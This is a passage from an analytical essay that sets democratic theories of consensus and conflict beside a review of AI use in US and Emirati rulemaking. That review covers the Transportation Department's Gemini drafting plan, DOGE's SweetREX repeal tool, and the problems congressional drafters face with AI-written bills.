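People can also agree about their dispute without agreeing on its answer. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, who named this meta-consensus, distinguished three kinds in a 2006 article. People can accept that the other side's values are legitimate, accept that its factual beliefs are credible, or agree on what the options are and how they relate to each other. Agreement on the procedure for deciding is a related kind.

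Agreement about the options has a mathematical benefit. Suppose three committee members are choosing a low, medium or high cap on rents and rank them as follows:

- Member A: low, medium, high
- Member B: medium, high, low
- Member C: high, low, medium

The committee votes on two options at a time. Low beats medium by two votes to one (A and C), medium beats high (A and B), and high beats low (B and C). Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

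The problem arises because C prefers both extremes to the middle. If all three agree that they are deciding how strict the cap should be, and each prefers options closer to their own favourite, C has to rank medium above low. Medium then beats low (B and C) and still beats high. The group now has an option that wins whatever order the options are voted on, though no member has changed their first choice. Economists call such preferences single-peaked because each person's support falls on either side of one favourite.

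Christian List and colleagues looked for this effect in data from Deliberative Polls, in which random samples of citizens answer the same questions before and after discussing an issue. They reported in 2013 that participants' rankings had moved closer to the single-peaked pattern, but agreement on the policies themselves had not generally risen. So deliberation can make a vote more meaningful without making people agree.

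Meta-consensus is still a form of agreement, and someone may have arranged it. Once everyone accepts that the question is how high to set the rent cap, a tenant who thinks private landlords should not own most of a city's housing has already lost much of the argument.

### The agonists' objection

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, built a theory around objections of this kind. In her view, politics always divides people into "us" and "them", and no procedure will end that. But democracy can lead the sides to treat each other as adversaries, who fight each other's ideas while defending each other's right to hold them, rather than as enemies to destroy. Adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality but fight over what those words mean.

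For Mouffe, any consensus is the temporary result of power. One side has made its view look like common sense, and the consensus excludes whoever cannot accept that view. According to Hammond (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation*, Mouffe objects that deliberative theorists make the existing balance of power seem natural by looking for a "final rational resolution". Mouffe does not think better-run meetings would solve this, because before people can discuss anything they need some settled meanings, such as what counts as a "fair" rent, and she thinks power has already helped to settle them.

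The American theorists Bonnie Honig and William Connolly reach similar conclusions by other routes. In her 1993 book *Political Theory and the Displacement of Politics*, Honig argued that philosophers keep trying to settle political questions for good, and that every settlement leaves remainders, the people and claims that don't fit it. She wanted institutions to expect remainders and let them reopen the question. Connolly was more concerned with how people hold their beliefs. He asked for agonistic respect, in which each side fights for its deepest convictions while admitting that others can reasonably contest them.

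The Russian-British philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a reason to expect lasting conflict even where nobody dominates anybody. He thought that some human values are irreconcilable, since liberty can conflict with equality, and justice with mercy. *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, by the technology writer Wichers, quotes his view that the best politics can do is therefore to keep "an uneasy equilibrium" between them. The dispute over kidneys fits Berlin's description, because even a perfectly fair and well-informed group could split over whether years spent waiting should count for more than years of life to be gained. Wichers concludes that the merit of democracy is that it "institutionalizes losing". Opposition rights, judicial review and second chambers let people who lost keep their standing to try again.

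Some people who use Berlin's argument draw stronger conclusions than it supports. Even if no perfect answer exists, some answers can be much worse than others, and Berlin himself wanted people to make trade-offs. Many disputes also include a question of fact. For example, the airlines and the Department of Transportation disagreed about how many passengers take account of baggage fees, which researchers can count. A summariser that described such a dispute as a clash of values would mislead officials as badly as one that blamed every clash of values on misunderstanding.

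### Calm talk and unequal speakers

Other critics object mainly to the kind of talk that is supposed to produce agreement, and less to agreement itself. Many of them are "difference democrats", who want democratic politics to put the perspectives of historically oppressed groups first. Scudder (2015) also counts agonists as difference democrats, but distinguishes those who give up the deliberative ideal altogether, such as Mouffe and Connolly, from those who do not, such as Iris Marion Young.

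In her 1997 article *Against Deliberation*, Lynn Sanders objected that advocates of deliberation assume the mutual respect it requires without checking for it. She drew on research into American juries, where men and people of higher status tended to talk more and to lead. A demand for calm, general, well-ordered argument suits people who already speak that way at work, and others pay attention to them. Sanders preferred to start with testimony, in which people describe their situation in their own words without having to present it as a contribution to the common good.

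Young argued that a person can be included in a discussion and still be left out, if the others treat their way of speaking as emotional or irrelevant. To widen deliberation, she defended greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument. Officials can learn things from a story that an argument leaves out. For example, a tenant's account of choosing between rent and heating shows what a small increase means to someone on a low income, which an average figure does not.

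In 1990, Nancy Fraser questioned whether everyone should be in one discussion. A subordinate group that can talk only in the general public sphere, in front of more powerful people, has nowhere to work out what it wants. She used the term "subaltern counterpublics" for the separate spaces where such groups develop their own account of their interests. In their journals, bookshops, conferences and local meetings, American feminists found words such as "sexual harassment" for things that women had lacked a public way to describe, and then took those words to the wider public.

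Fraser's point adds to the case for calendar time. A group needs time to organise around an objection it already has, and it may need longer to discover what its objection is. A consultation that collects individual opinions on the day a proposal appears does so before any such group has met, and summarising those opinions faster will not change that.

Deliberative theorists have accepted much of this criticism. Hammond reports wide agreement among them that deliberation can include many forms of speech and need not end in consensus. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* defends bargaining and voting as legitimate methods and argues that people should bring their interests into the discussion, because some conflicts "cannot without distortion be subsumed in a larger common good". Letting people tell stories is a weak remedy, however, because the official who reads them still decides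 how much they count beside a cost estimate.

### How would agonists decide?

A city that wants a rent cap eventually has to choose a number. Mouffe supports the conventional way of choosing, through elections, parties and parliaments, so the adversaries campaign and then vote. To do that, they must agree on the rules and the basic values behind them. Habermas demanded nearly the same thing when he said that citizens need a consensus only on their constitution's basic intention.

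Habermas raises another objection to "radical pluralists", though he does not name Mouffe as one. They hold that opinions differ too much for reasoning to produce a decision, so legitimacy can require only a fair procedure for counting votes. But if the reasons people give make no difference to the result, voters will eventually notice. Following the philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose book he was reviewing, Habermas asks why they would then keep arguing.

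Agonists can reply that people argue to win supporters, and that this affects the result. They also need to explain why losers obey. The best explanation here comes from *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025), which draws on the political scientist Adam Przeworski. Losers keep to the rules because they have a reasonable chance of winning later, even if they don't think the winners were right.

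This works for a large party that expects to be back in office in five years, but badly for a group that makes up two percent of the population and will lose every vote that concerns it. Habermas's promise that the group may yet persuade the majority may not help it much more. Such a group depends on rights that a majority cannot easily remove and on courts that will hear it, so both theories must include these protections.

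Mouffe distinguishes adversaries from enemies, but somebody has to decide who counts as an enemy, and by her own theory that decision is an exercise of power. She accepts this and wants the distinction to stay open to challenge. This gives little guidance to an official who must decide whether a hostile submission belongs in the record.

### When is agreement real?

Deliberative theorists can explain how a decision gets its authority, but they need a way to distinguish real agreement from a text that people merely stopped resisting. A group may endorse a statement because its members are tired, because the wording is vague enough to mean two things, or because someone would lose a friend or a job by objecting.

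Jezierska quotes Habermas as saying that all consensus "rests on the power of negation held by independent subjects". By that test, agreement is worthless if nobody could have refused it. A facilitator can therefore let people refuse privately and without penalty. Asking each person separately what the text requires and why they support it would expose vague wording and show whether the group has reached a consensus or a compromise. Both can be good outcomes, but a compromise is more likely to need renegotiating when circumstances change.

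Another check is to ask people for their opinions again later, as the political scientist Michael Neblo did in a study that Habermas describes. Neblo first asked people for their opinions on issues such as affirmative action and a flat tax. Five weeks later he put them in groups to debate the same issues and reach a decision, and five weeks after that he asked for their individual opinions again. The groups' decisions were quite different from their members' initial opinions. Opinions moved in one direction instead of polarising, people were better informed, and impersonal arguments tended to count for more than personal relations.

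Conformity could also explain movement in one direction. The later interview and the finding about impersonal arguments make learning the more likely explanation, but they do not rule out conformity. Habermas thought small studies like this gave only limited support to a theory about whole societies.

Some false agreements would pass all of these tests. People may sincerely support an arrangement, give reasons for it and repeat them weeks later, simply because they have never seen an alternative. Hammond takes this hidden coercion very seriously, and on this point a critical theorist such as Habermas comes closest to Mouffe. No questionnaire will detect it reliably. Hammond's remedy, taken from other theorists, is to treat every agreement as fallible, so that anyone who later sees a problem has good grounds to object.

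### Hammond's reply to the agonists

Marit Hammond thinks much of the quarrel comes from critics and supporters both misreading deliberative democracy as holding as many near-ideal discussions as possible. In Hammond's reading, Habermas never intended the ideal speech situation as a design for meetings. It never fully exists, but people have to presuppose something like it to have any reason to argue with each other. The gap between this expectation and the actual discussion is useful because it lets them notice that someone went unheard or that a reason was only a pretext.

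Deliberative democracy then becomes a political culture in which citizens expect reasons from those in power and object when they don't get them. A country could hold many citizens' assemblies and still lack this culture. An assembly might even weaken it if the sponsor chooses the agenda and then cites the event as proof that the public has spoken. Hammond quotes Habermas's 2023 remark that people who believe they are right add "fuel to the fire of political disputes", and concludes that agonists and deliberative democrats must actually agree.

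This is a convincing reading of the later Habermas, and the 2020 commentary supports it. But the claim that the two sides agree goes too far. Habermas held that a question of justice can have an answer that is equally in everyone's interest, and that good enough reasons could convince everyone of it. Berlin denied that all genuine values fit together, and Mouffe denied that reasons can ever be separated from power as Habermas's view requires. People who disagree about this will also disagree about whether a unanimous vote is a sign of success or a reason to check who was left out.

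Hammond's account also gives little practical help. Nobody can create a culture on demand, and an official with thousands of comments to read in a few days still needs a method. But the account usefully suggests asking of any tool whether the people who use it become more able and more inclined to object.

### Small groups or lasting publics?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think that research on AI and democracy has taken the wrong ideas from deliberative theory by concentrating on mini-publics and deliberation among randomly selected citizens. They suspect that this approach appeals to engineers because it treats politics as collecting individual beliefs and finding the best point of agreement, and treats parties and movements as outdated.

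Farrell and Han start from the idea that people usually form their political views in groups, among family, colleagues and fellow members, and enter politics because they have attached themselves to a cause. Groups that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to compromise, since each expects to need the others again. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, Farrell and Han say that a public comes into being when people affected by a problem recognise it and act together to resolve it. The members and their common understanding shape each other, and a mini-public that meets for a few weekends has little time for this process.

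Farrell and Han, drawing on David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, say that reaching an acceptable compromise on kidney allocation took a decade. That is half of Tessler and colleagues' figure, perhaps because Farrell and Han count from a later point. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first and then had to share it with patients and donor families. One source Robinson quotes calls the competing ideals irreconcilable and the final result "some sort of sausage". Most of those involved could accept it, and Farrell and Han think that years of being thrown together made this possible. An AI mediator might have proposed the same ten variables much sooner, but to people with less reason to stand by them. Patients waiting for a kidney might still have preferred the earlier proposal.

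Their other example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota organising group that includes churches, 46 Muslim centres and organisations, rural white working-class members and 500 child-care centres. It belonged to a coalition that won a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its side had a one-seat majority in the state Senate. The year before, the US Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion. ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and parts of its rural base supported the ruling. The group stayed together by reviewing the goals its members shared and agreeing on where each could pursue its own position. Its organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday. The group did not need a joint statement on abortion, and trying to write one might have split it.

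The account of this success comes mainly from ISAIAH's former director, and Farrell and Han concede that most groups do not work so well and that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. They also admit to overstating their contrast with deliberative theorists. Their evidence against mini-publics is thin, citing the apparent failure of President Macron's assemblies in France. In Ireland, however, Wichers reports that a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members made recommendations on abortion that about 66 percent of voters later approved. The assembly helped break a political deadlock, but the whole electorate made the decision. Habermas gave mini-publics the same limited role, as pioneers that cannot replace the population's decision.

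Farrell and Han offer research questions more than findings. They ask whether campaigns that use AI to send each voter a tailored message will produce majorities with no common purpose. They also ask whether a mediator could help an existing coalition find shared aims, and whether an openly partisan assistant might be more useful to a group than one that seeks the middle ground.

The requirements in the table are inferences from what the theorists in this dispute ask of people and institutions, because most of them were not writing about software.

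| Theory | A drafting tool should | A summariser should | An AI mediator should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative democracy | Give reasons for each provision that opponents can answer | Report the arguments on each side and the evidence for them | Let people refuse freely, and record whether they share reasons or only wording |
| Agonistic democracy | Show the alternatives it rejected and who loses | Keep opposing positions apart | Be able to finish without a group statement, and publish dissent beside any statement it produces |
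| Berlin's value pluralism | Say which value gives way to which | Separate conflicts of value from disputes of fact | Present a trade-off as a trade-off |
| Difference democracy | Use language that affected people can follow | Preserve testimony in people's own words | Let weaker groups confer among themselves first |
| Lasting publics | Be available to organised groups as well as officials | Show which groups hold which views | Support repeated bargaining between groups that will meet again |

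## How much faster does AI make rule-writing in government?

Officials who promote AI drafting tools have mostly promised speed. Their figures include a draft in 20 minutes and a 70 percent cut in lawmaking time, but nearly all of them are targets rather than measurements. Democratic theorists would want these tools to provide reasons, alternatives and a clear account of who would lose from a rule.

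### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Gemini, Google's LLM. The department, whose airline fee rule the Fifth Circuit vacated a few weeks later, also regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed some keywords into Gemini and got a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the part that binds people. Others remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, and that most of a preamble was "word salad". An agency uses the preamble to explain its reasons and answer objections, so lawyers who want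 to challenge a rule look there first.

According to notes from a January meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule, and that staff should be able to go from an idea to a text ready for White House review in 30 days. He wanted rules that were "good enough," not perfect or even very good, and added, "We're flooding the zone."

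None of these numbers describes a finished rule. The 80 to 90 percent figure is what people remembered from a sales pitch, the 20 minutes covers only generating the text, and the 30 days is a goal. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to lead the government in this, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". Zerzan did not limit his "good enough" standard to rules for which it is reasonable, such as one that corrects an address. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until the previous August, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

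The plan has produced less in public than Zerzan suggested. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not yet published it. In July 2026, Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* still gave no example of a published rule written by an LLM. The department has acknowledged a narrower use. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, mentions agentic AI (software that carries out several steps without a person directing each one) that sorts public comments and detects their sentiment.

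Meanwhile, the department reinstated internal procedural requirements it had repealed in 2021, through a final rule published in April 2026 (Federal Register, *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures*, 2026). The business aviation association NBAA (2026) describes the rule as "restoring transparency and public input mechanisms". If the department follows these requirements, it will find it harder to issue many rules quickly.

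### What a fast draft can save

The airline fee rule can be used to estimate how the department's targets would affect a whole procedure. It took about 33 months from presidential order to final text. The proposal took 15 months, the two comment windows and the gap between them took five or six, and the final rule took nearly 13 more. If staff had spent only 30 days on the proposal and 30 days on the final rule, and OIRA's White House review had taken a full 90 days each time, the total would have been 13 or 14 months, about 60 percent less.

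This estimate is generous to AI, because it assumes that the tools would speed up thinking as much as writing. Only two of the remaining months would be spent working on the rule, and nearly all the rest would go to OIRA review and public comment. Even a model that drafted instantly could therefore save only those two months. To move any faster, an agency would have to shorten the review or the comment period.

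US policy has already started to shorten the steps that follow drafting. OIRA's October 2025 memo on skipping notice and comment also shortens White House review of repeals. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of 14 days when an agency considers the old rule unlawful on its face. If drafting took 30 days, a repeal would go from idea to final text in about six weeks. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, fears that the shorter reviews will reduce "analytical rigor, interagency coordination, and accountability". Separately, the health department has dropped a long-standing promise to seek comments on rules about grants and benefits, which the law does not require. Neither change depends on AI, but both make fast drafting more valuable to an agency because it waits less afterwards.

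### How SweetREX deletes a rule

SweetREX, a tool for repealing rules, is the AI drafting tool with the best-documented workings. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk initially led, built it and pitched it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. The legal group Democracy Forward later obtained DOGE's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* through a public records request. The files include the pitch slides and the guide for staff who review the tool's recommendations.

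The software gives an LLM each section of a department's regulations, along with the statutes cited as its authority, to judge whether those statutes require the section. A prompt of more than 8,000 words lists nine criteria for finding text to cut. Four concern legal authority, such as whether the agency went beyond what Congress allowed. Three are policy judgements about whether a section's costs exceed its benefits, whether it holds back innovation and whether it burdens small businesses. The last two cover text that only repeats a statute and text that classifies people by race.

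The model's criteria describe a regulation that "appears based on" an unlawful delegation of power, but the guide for human reviewers describes one that "is based on" such a delegation. A reviewer could easily assume that the model has established a violation when it has only identified a possible one.

Staff receive the results in a spreadsheet with one row per section and a yes or no under "Statutorily Required". They can exclude a section, perhaps because another rulemaking already deals with it. Otherwise they agree or disagree with the model's answer.

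| The model's finding | Reviewer agrees | Reviewer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| A statute requires the section | The section stays, and the reviewer looks for clauses to cut | The section goes, with about one sentence of explanation |
| No statute requires it | The section goes, with no explanation needed | The section stays, with three or four sentences of explanation, and the reviewer looks for clauses to cut |

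The guide calls elimination "the default case". As the table shows, overriding the model to keep a section takes more writing than overriding it to delete one, and accepting a recommended deletion takes none. Every section that is kept is searched again for clauses to remove. Policy staff don't recheck sections marked for deletion, although a lawyer still has to sign off.

Reviewers can overrule the model on any section, restore single clauses, add deletions and make small changes of wording, but only in the yellow cells, because the software ignores edits anywhere else. A reviewer who thinks that a rule needs rewriting must send it to a separate process, which the guide describes as a last resort. If the model flagged HUD's ban on sex discrimination in mortgage assistance, a reviewer who wanted to save it would have to explain why it was essential to the agency's mission, legal duties or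 programmes. A good reviewer would probably mention borrowers, but the form has no column for who relies on a section.

The reviewer then recommends a legal route for the deletion. The guide suggests an ordinary proposal, open to comments, for deletions that might be controversial or have a large impact. For routine deletions it suggests a direct final rule, which skips the proposal and takes effect unless somebody raises a serious objection, and for urgent ones an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication and invites comments afterwards. The categories are sensible, but a reviewer who has just recommended a deletion may not be the best judge of whether others will object.

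When the lawyers upload the finished spreadsheet, the software returns a marked-up copy of the regulation and two draft notices, one for a proposed rule and one for a direct final rule, which would avoid a comment period before the decision. DOGE said it supplied both because the extra effort was minimal. The lawyers therefore always have a draft of the direct final rule and no longer have to spend hours writing it. They edit the drafts, and policy staff see them again before they go to OIRA. If there is a comment period, the software later groups the comments by argument, the lawyers select the arguments they want in the final rule, and the software emails a draft of that rule within minutes.

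DOGE claimed that SweetREX would save 93 percent of the time and increase output fifteenfold. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that this meant cutting the time needed to deal with more than 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4. But the heading on DOGE's slide describes the hours as averages per regulatory section for research, drafting and comments combined. Either way, they look like guesses. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the assumptions about comments were "wildly incorrect", because reviewing them often took weeks even for rules the department wanted out quickly. This suggests that the people who made the slides had not measured the work they proposed to automate, though the tool could still save a lot of time.

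### Half the rule book

DOGE wanted to use an AI tool to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, which summarises a Washington Post report, says DOGE counted over 200,000 rules and concluded that 100,000 of them "can be deleted". Agencies were supposed to finish their lists of rules to eliminate by 1 September 2025, and Dobkin and colleagues give January 2026 as the target for the cuts. HUD staff had already used the tool for decisions on 1,083 sections, and one employee said it had sometimes misread the law.

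OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* lists 646 deregulatory actions that agencies took in the administration's first eight months. Of these, 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the collected text of the rules in force. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that the other 428 were guidance documents, policy letters and internal papers of the kind every new administration reverses. Most of the 218 removed text that no longer had any effect. The agriculture department, for example, took credit for cutting rules for tobacco programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years before.

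Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found that the Trump administration had eliminated only a handful of major rules in more than a year. Experts across the political spectrum told Government Executive (2026) that the administration had overstated its cuts, though they agreed it had changed how agencies make and repeal rules.

The 218 actions can't be compared directly with DOGE's goal of removing 100,000 rules, because one action can delete many sections and OIRA's count stopped before January. Still, each action would have had to remove about 459 rules on average to reach that goal, which would be a very high number for what was mostly minor cleanup. It is also unclear how many of the actions relied on AI. A person familiar with the HUD files told FedScoop that the files do not show whether the department wrote or rescinded any rules because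 of SweetREX's recommendations.

Such a tool may be best at clearing out obsolete rules. A model can search the whole Code for references to repealed statutes much faster than a lawyer can, and a lawyer can check each result in minutes. Removing an obsolete tobacco rule harms nobody. But before a rule that still has an effect is removed, someone has to decide whether its benefits justify its costs, and the people who benefit will want to be heard.

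### Speed in the United Arab Emirates

The most ambitious official projection comes from the United Arab Emirates, which does not have competitive elections. In April 2025, its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services in one AI system. The government expected the system to cut lawmaking time by 70 percent. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said it would also track the effects of laws and regularly suggest amendments.

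The government announced the 70 percent figure when it created the office, before there were any results to measure. Testing the figure would require knowing how long Emirati laws used to take and which stages the office had shortened.

The projection is more plausible in the United Arab Emirates than it would be in the United States. The country bans political parties. Its Federal National Council, half of whose 40 members are appointed by the rulers, can debate bills and recommend changes but cannot block them. Officials' work, which software can speed up, therefore probably accounts for a larger share of the time a law takes. By the estimate for the airline fee rule, meeting the US department's own targets would have saved about 60 percent of the time, and people outside the department accounted for most of the rest. To match the Emirati figure, a democracy would have to start reducing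 the time those people get.

Opponents of a law in the Emirates already have little formal time to object, but haste can still harm people there. Officials need time to find errors under any constitution. Residents also have to keep up with the law, and a system that keeps suggesting amendments could produce the constant change that Madison complained about. At the panel covered by Government Executive, Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, said that a company that replaced its workers with poor AI would lose sales, whereas a government faces only a political check. That check is even weaker where voters cannot remove the government.

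### The arithmetic of attention

When an agency publishes more proposals at once, outside groups have fewer hours to spend on each, even if the law gives them the same number of days to comment. Suppose the groups that follow an agency's work have 600 hours of expert time between them during a 60-day comment period. They can spend 60 hours on each proposal if the agency publishes 10, but only 12 hours on each if it publishes 50.

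Cutting the time per proposal to a fifth reduces scrutiny by more than that, because some of the work on each proposal takes a fixed amount of time. If reading a proposal and the law behind it takes 10 hours, the reviewers originally had 50 hours left per proposal to test the estimates, consult the people affected and write an objection. With 50 proposals, they have two hours left for each, and with more than 60 they could not read them all. They would probably study a few closely and let the rest go, so a harmful change could pass unnoticed among dozens of routine ones even if the agency did not plan to hide it.

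AI can help reviewers too. If it cut the reading from 10 hours to two, they would have 10 hours left for each of the 50 proposals instead of two, which is still only a fifth of what they had before. To let them examine each proposal as thoroughly as before, AI would also have to speed up the testing, consulting and writing, but reviewers can consult a tenants' association only when its members can meet. The agency's own staff have to divide their time too. At DOGE's figure of 2.4 hours per section, deleting 100,000 sections would still take 240,000 hours, or about 120 years of full-time work for one person.

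So far there has been no surge in new rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Mid-year 2026* (2026) counted 1,454 final rules by 30 June, a pace of about 2,900 for the year. That would be more than the 2,441 of 2025, but the institute, which favours deregulation, says the annual total has fallen below 3,000 only twice before. However, a typical rule takes over a year from proposal to final text, so most proposals drafted with Gemini in 2026 would not show up in the count until 2027. The White House has also been demanding fewer new rules, which could hide any effect of easier drafting.

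According to Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, the Trump administration's 2026 regulatory plan lists 702 deregulatory actions, up from 482 in the previous plan. If those actions were of similar size and all needed outside review, the same reviewers would have about 69 percent as much time for each. That is a much smaller reduction than the drop to a fifth, and nobody has shown that AI caused the increase in planned actions.

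### Reasons that a court can check

US law limits how far an agency can go with "good enough". The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind notice and comment, requires agencies to make reasoned decisions. Lauren McFerran, who directs the AFL-CIO union federation's Tech Institute, said at the same panel as Zipperer that courts look for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision. She thinks judges may not find one if an advanced AI system reached the result by steps that nobody can trace. Former federal officials have also warned that courts could overturn rules made with AI, SEJ reports. These are predictions, and McFerran cited no case where this had happened.

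This objection seems too strong if AI is used only for drafting. Nobody can trace the steps in a lawyer's thinking either, and US courts have long refused to question officials about how they reached their decisions unless there are strong signs of bad faith. Judges mainly read the reasons the agency gave. If those reasons are sound and answer the significant comments, it should not matter whether a person or an AI drafted them.

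The objection is stronger when the model helps make the decision. A SweetREX reviewer who selects "agree" accepts both the model's decision and its rationale, so the draft notice may present reasoning that no official thought through as the agency's own. The rationale may also depend on an assumption that the model did not mention. In the airline case, opponents could object to the Rupp study in court because it appeared in the final rule, but they could not have objected to a premise that existed only in a prompt. Government Executive (2025) quotes a related suggestion that challengers might ask who had influenced the model and whether an industry had paid for it.

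Misreading a statute has also become riskier for agencies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. According to Dobkin and colleagues, early results suggest that the government now wins about half of such disputes, down from about 70 percent. SweetREX uses the decision as a reason to delete rules. But the decision also applies to repeals, so an agency that accepts a model's misreading of a statute can expect less deference in court. A court loss would then cancel out the time saved on drafting.

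Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, has pointed out that people who want to challenge AI-drafted rules cannot tell which ones they are. HUD's public inventory of its AI uses does not list SweetREX, and FedScoop's source said that nobody could detect the tool's influence by reading the Federal Register. Most of what outsiders know has come from leaks, records requests and lawsuits. Democracy Forward sued four agencies for records on the use of AI in deregulation, and Student Defense sued the Department of Education over its alleged use of AI to review and answer comments.

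Undisclosed AI authorship matters less if a court will judge only the published reasons. An invented citation or a misread statute is a flaw whoever wrote it, and opponents can find it without knowing that the agency used Gemini. But their time is limited, and if they knew which passages a model wrote, they could check those citations first. They could also argue more easily that no official had considered their comments, a failure that polished replies can conceal. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives agencies more reason to avoid visible errors than to do the thinking themselves.

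### The case for helping agencies

Many agencies need help. By ProPublica's count, the Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of the president's second term, including more than 100 attorneys. When an agency lacks the staff to write a rule, the old one stays in force, and an outdated safety standard can kill people. If AI let the remaining lawyers finish an overdue pipeline rule a year sooner, that could do more good than an extra year of meetings.

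Some of the work is also drudgery. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that contractors used to photocopy public comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. Software now does this sorting quickly, though it may not handle unusual comments well. An article from the National Academy of Public Administration argues that AI could tag the text of rules by meaning. Officials could then find duplicated requirements and old rules due for review, and members of the public, who have the least time to spare, could find the parts that concern them faster.

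Skerry (2026), in a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, takes the opposite view, that the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all. This would rule out using AI to find defunct tobacco rules as well as to draft safety standards. Dooling's position is easier to defend. She thinks agencies should try the tools, but "with a lot of skepticism", because producing many words is not the same as making a good decision.

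The staffing argument has a weakness, which Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America pointed out to ProPublica. The experts who left are the ones who would have caught the model's mistakes. A department with few pipeline engineers needs more help writing a pipeline rule but is less able to judge that help. One employee who saw the demonstration understood the presenter to mean that staff would become proofreaders, and someone who only checks a rule's wording could miss an unsafe pressure limit.

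If Gemini needs 20 minutes to draft a rule, staff have almost all of the department's 30 days left to test the draft, look for missing evidence and talk to the people the rule will affect. Doing that properly for one rule at a time would be better, but Zerzan's talk of flooding the zone suggests that he wanted staff to use the time to produce more rules.

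## What happens in parliaments when drafts become cheap?

A department's general counsel can tell staff to draft faster or to stop, but nobody has that authority over a legislature. Each member of the US House of Representatives can request as many bills and amendments as they like, and a small office of lawyers turns the requests into text that would work as law. Now that members' staff write first drafts with chatbots, the same lawyers have to check those drafts.

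### The House's drafting lawyers

The House Office of Legislative Counsel is a nonpartisan service for members and committees. Its attorneys work out which statutes a bill must change and whether the text would do what the member wants, but they don't judge whether the idea is good. They also teach staff to understand and explain the resulting text.

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Congress used to draft tax law. Ward Hussey was the principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members first discussed the policy in a "conceptual markup", a committee session without statutory language. Hussey then questioned staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives before writing the bill. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee stopped holding purely conceptual markups and began to require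 legislative language first. Outside groups sent in more proposals, and text often came before anyone had settled the policy.

Chatbots have made it even easier to start with the text. In 2023 the California congressman Ted Lieu introduced a ChatGPT-written resolution that he called the first federal legislation by an AI, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* By August 2026, AI use was becoming routine in the House, four staffers involved in drafting told Politico. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills.

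### Why an AI draft can take longer to fix than to write

Politico reporter Owen Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. Stan (2026) relays the main finding in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*. According to a person who has advised the office on the technology, its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to draft it from scratch.

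Some of the errors are simple, such as misquoted statutes and flawed legal definitions. These can delay a bill or lead to lawsuits, according to NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals*. Misquotation matters more in a US bill than in most documents because many bills consist of instructions to strike words from an existing statute and insert others. If the words are no longer in the statute, the instruction may have no effect.

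Other errors look like good law. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI would miss whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. Suppose a member wants to help families with $1,000 of care costs. A deduction lowers taxable income by $1,000, which saves $220 for a family taxed at 22 percent. A credit takes $1,000 off the tax bill, but a family that owes no tax gets nothing unless the credit is refundable. A grant pays that family in cash, and an exclusion might leave an employer's contribution out of taxable income. A chatbot can write any of the four fluently, and a proofreader couldn't tell from the text that the member wanted a different one.

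This is probably why repair takes so long. An attorney who starts from an idea asks the member's staff what they want and writes it down. With an AI draft, the attorney must still ask those questions, but must also check every citation and find out whether odd provisions are deliberate. Staff who already have ten pages of confident legal prose may believe they have answered the questions.

The evidence for the time comparison is thin. It rests on people's impressions, and the clearest statement comes from one anonymous adviser. The office could test the comparison by logging the hours its attorneys spend on similar requests, some sent as a short description of the policy and some as an AI draft. The Congressional Research Service has tested AI systematically, trying six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. FedScoop reports that the vast majority failed its standards for accuracy, coherence,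 relevance and objectivity. Newer models with access to the current statutes should make fewer citation mistakes, but someone would still have to ask the member whether they meant a credit or a grant.

### The load on each attorney

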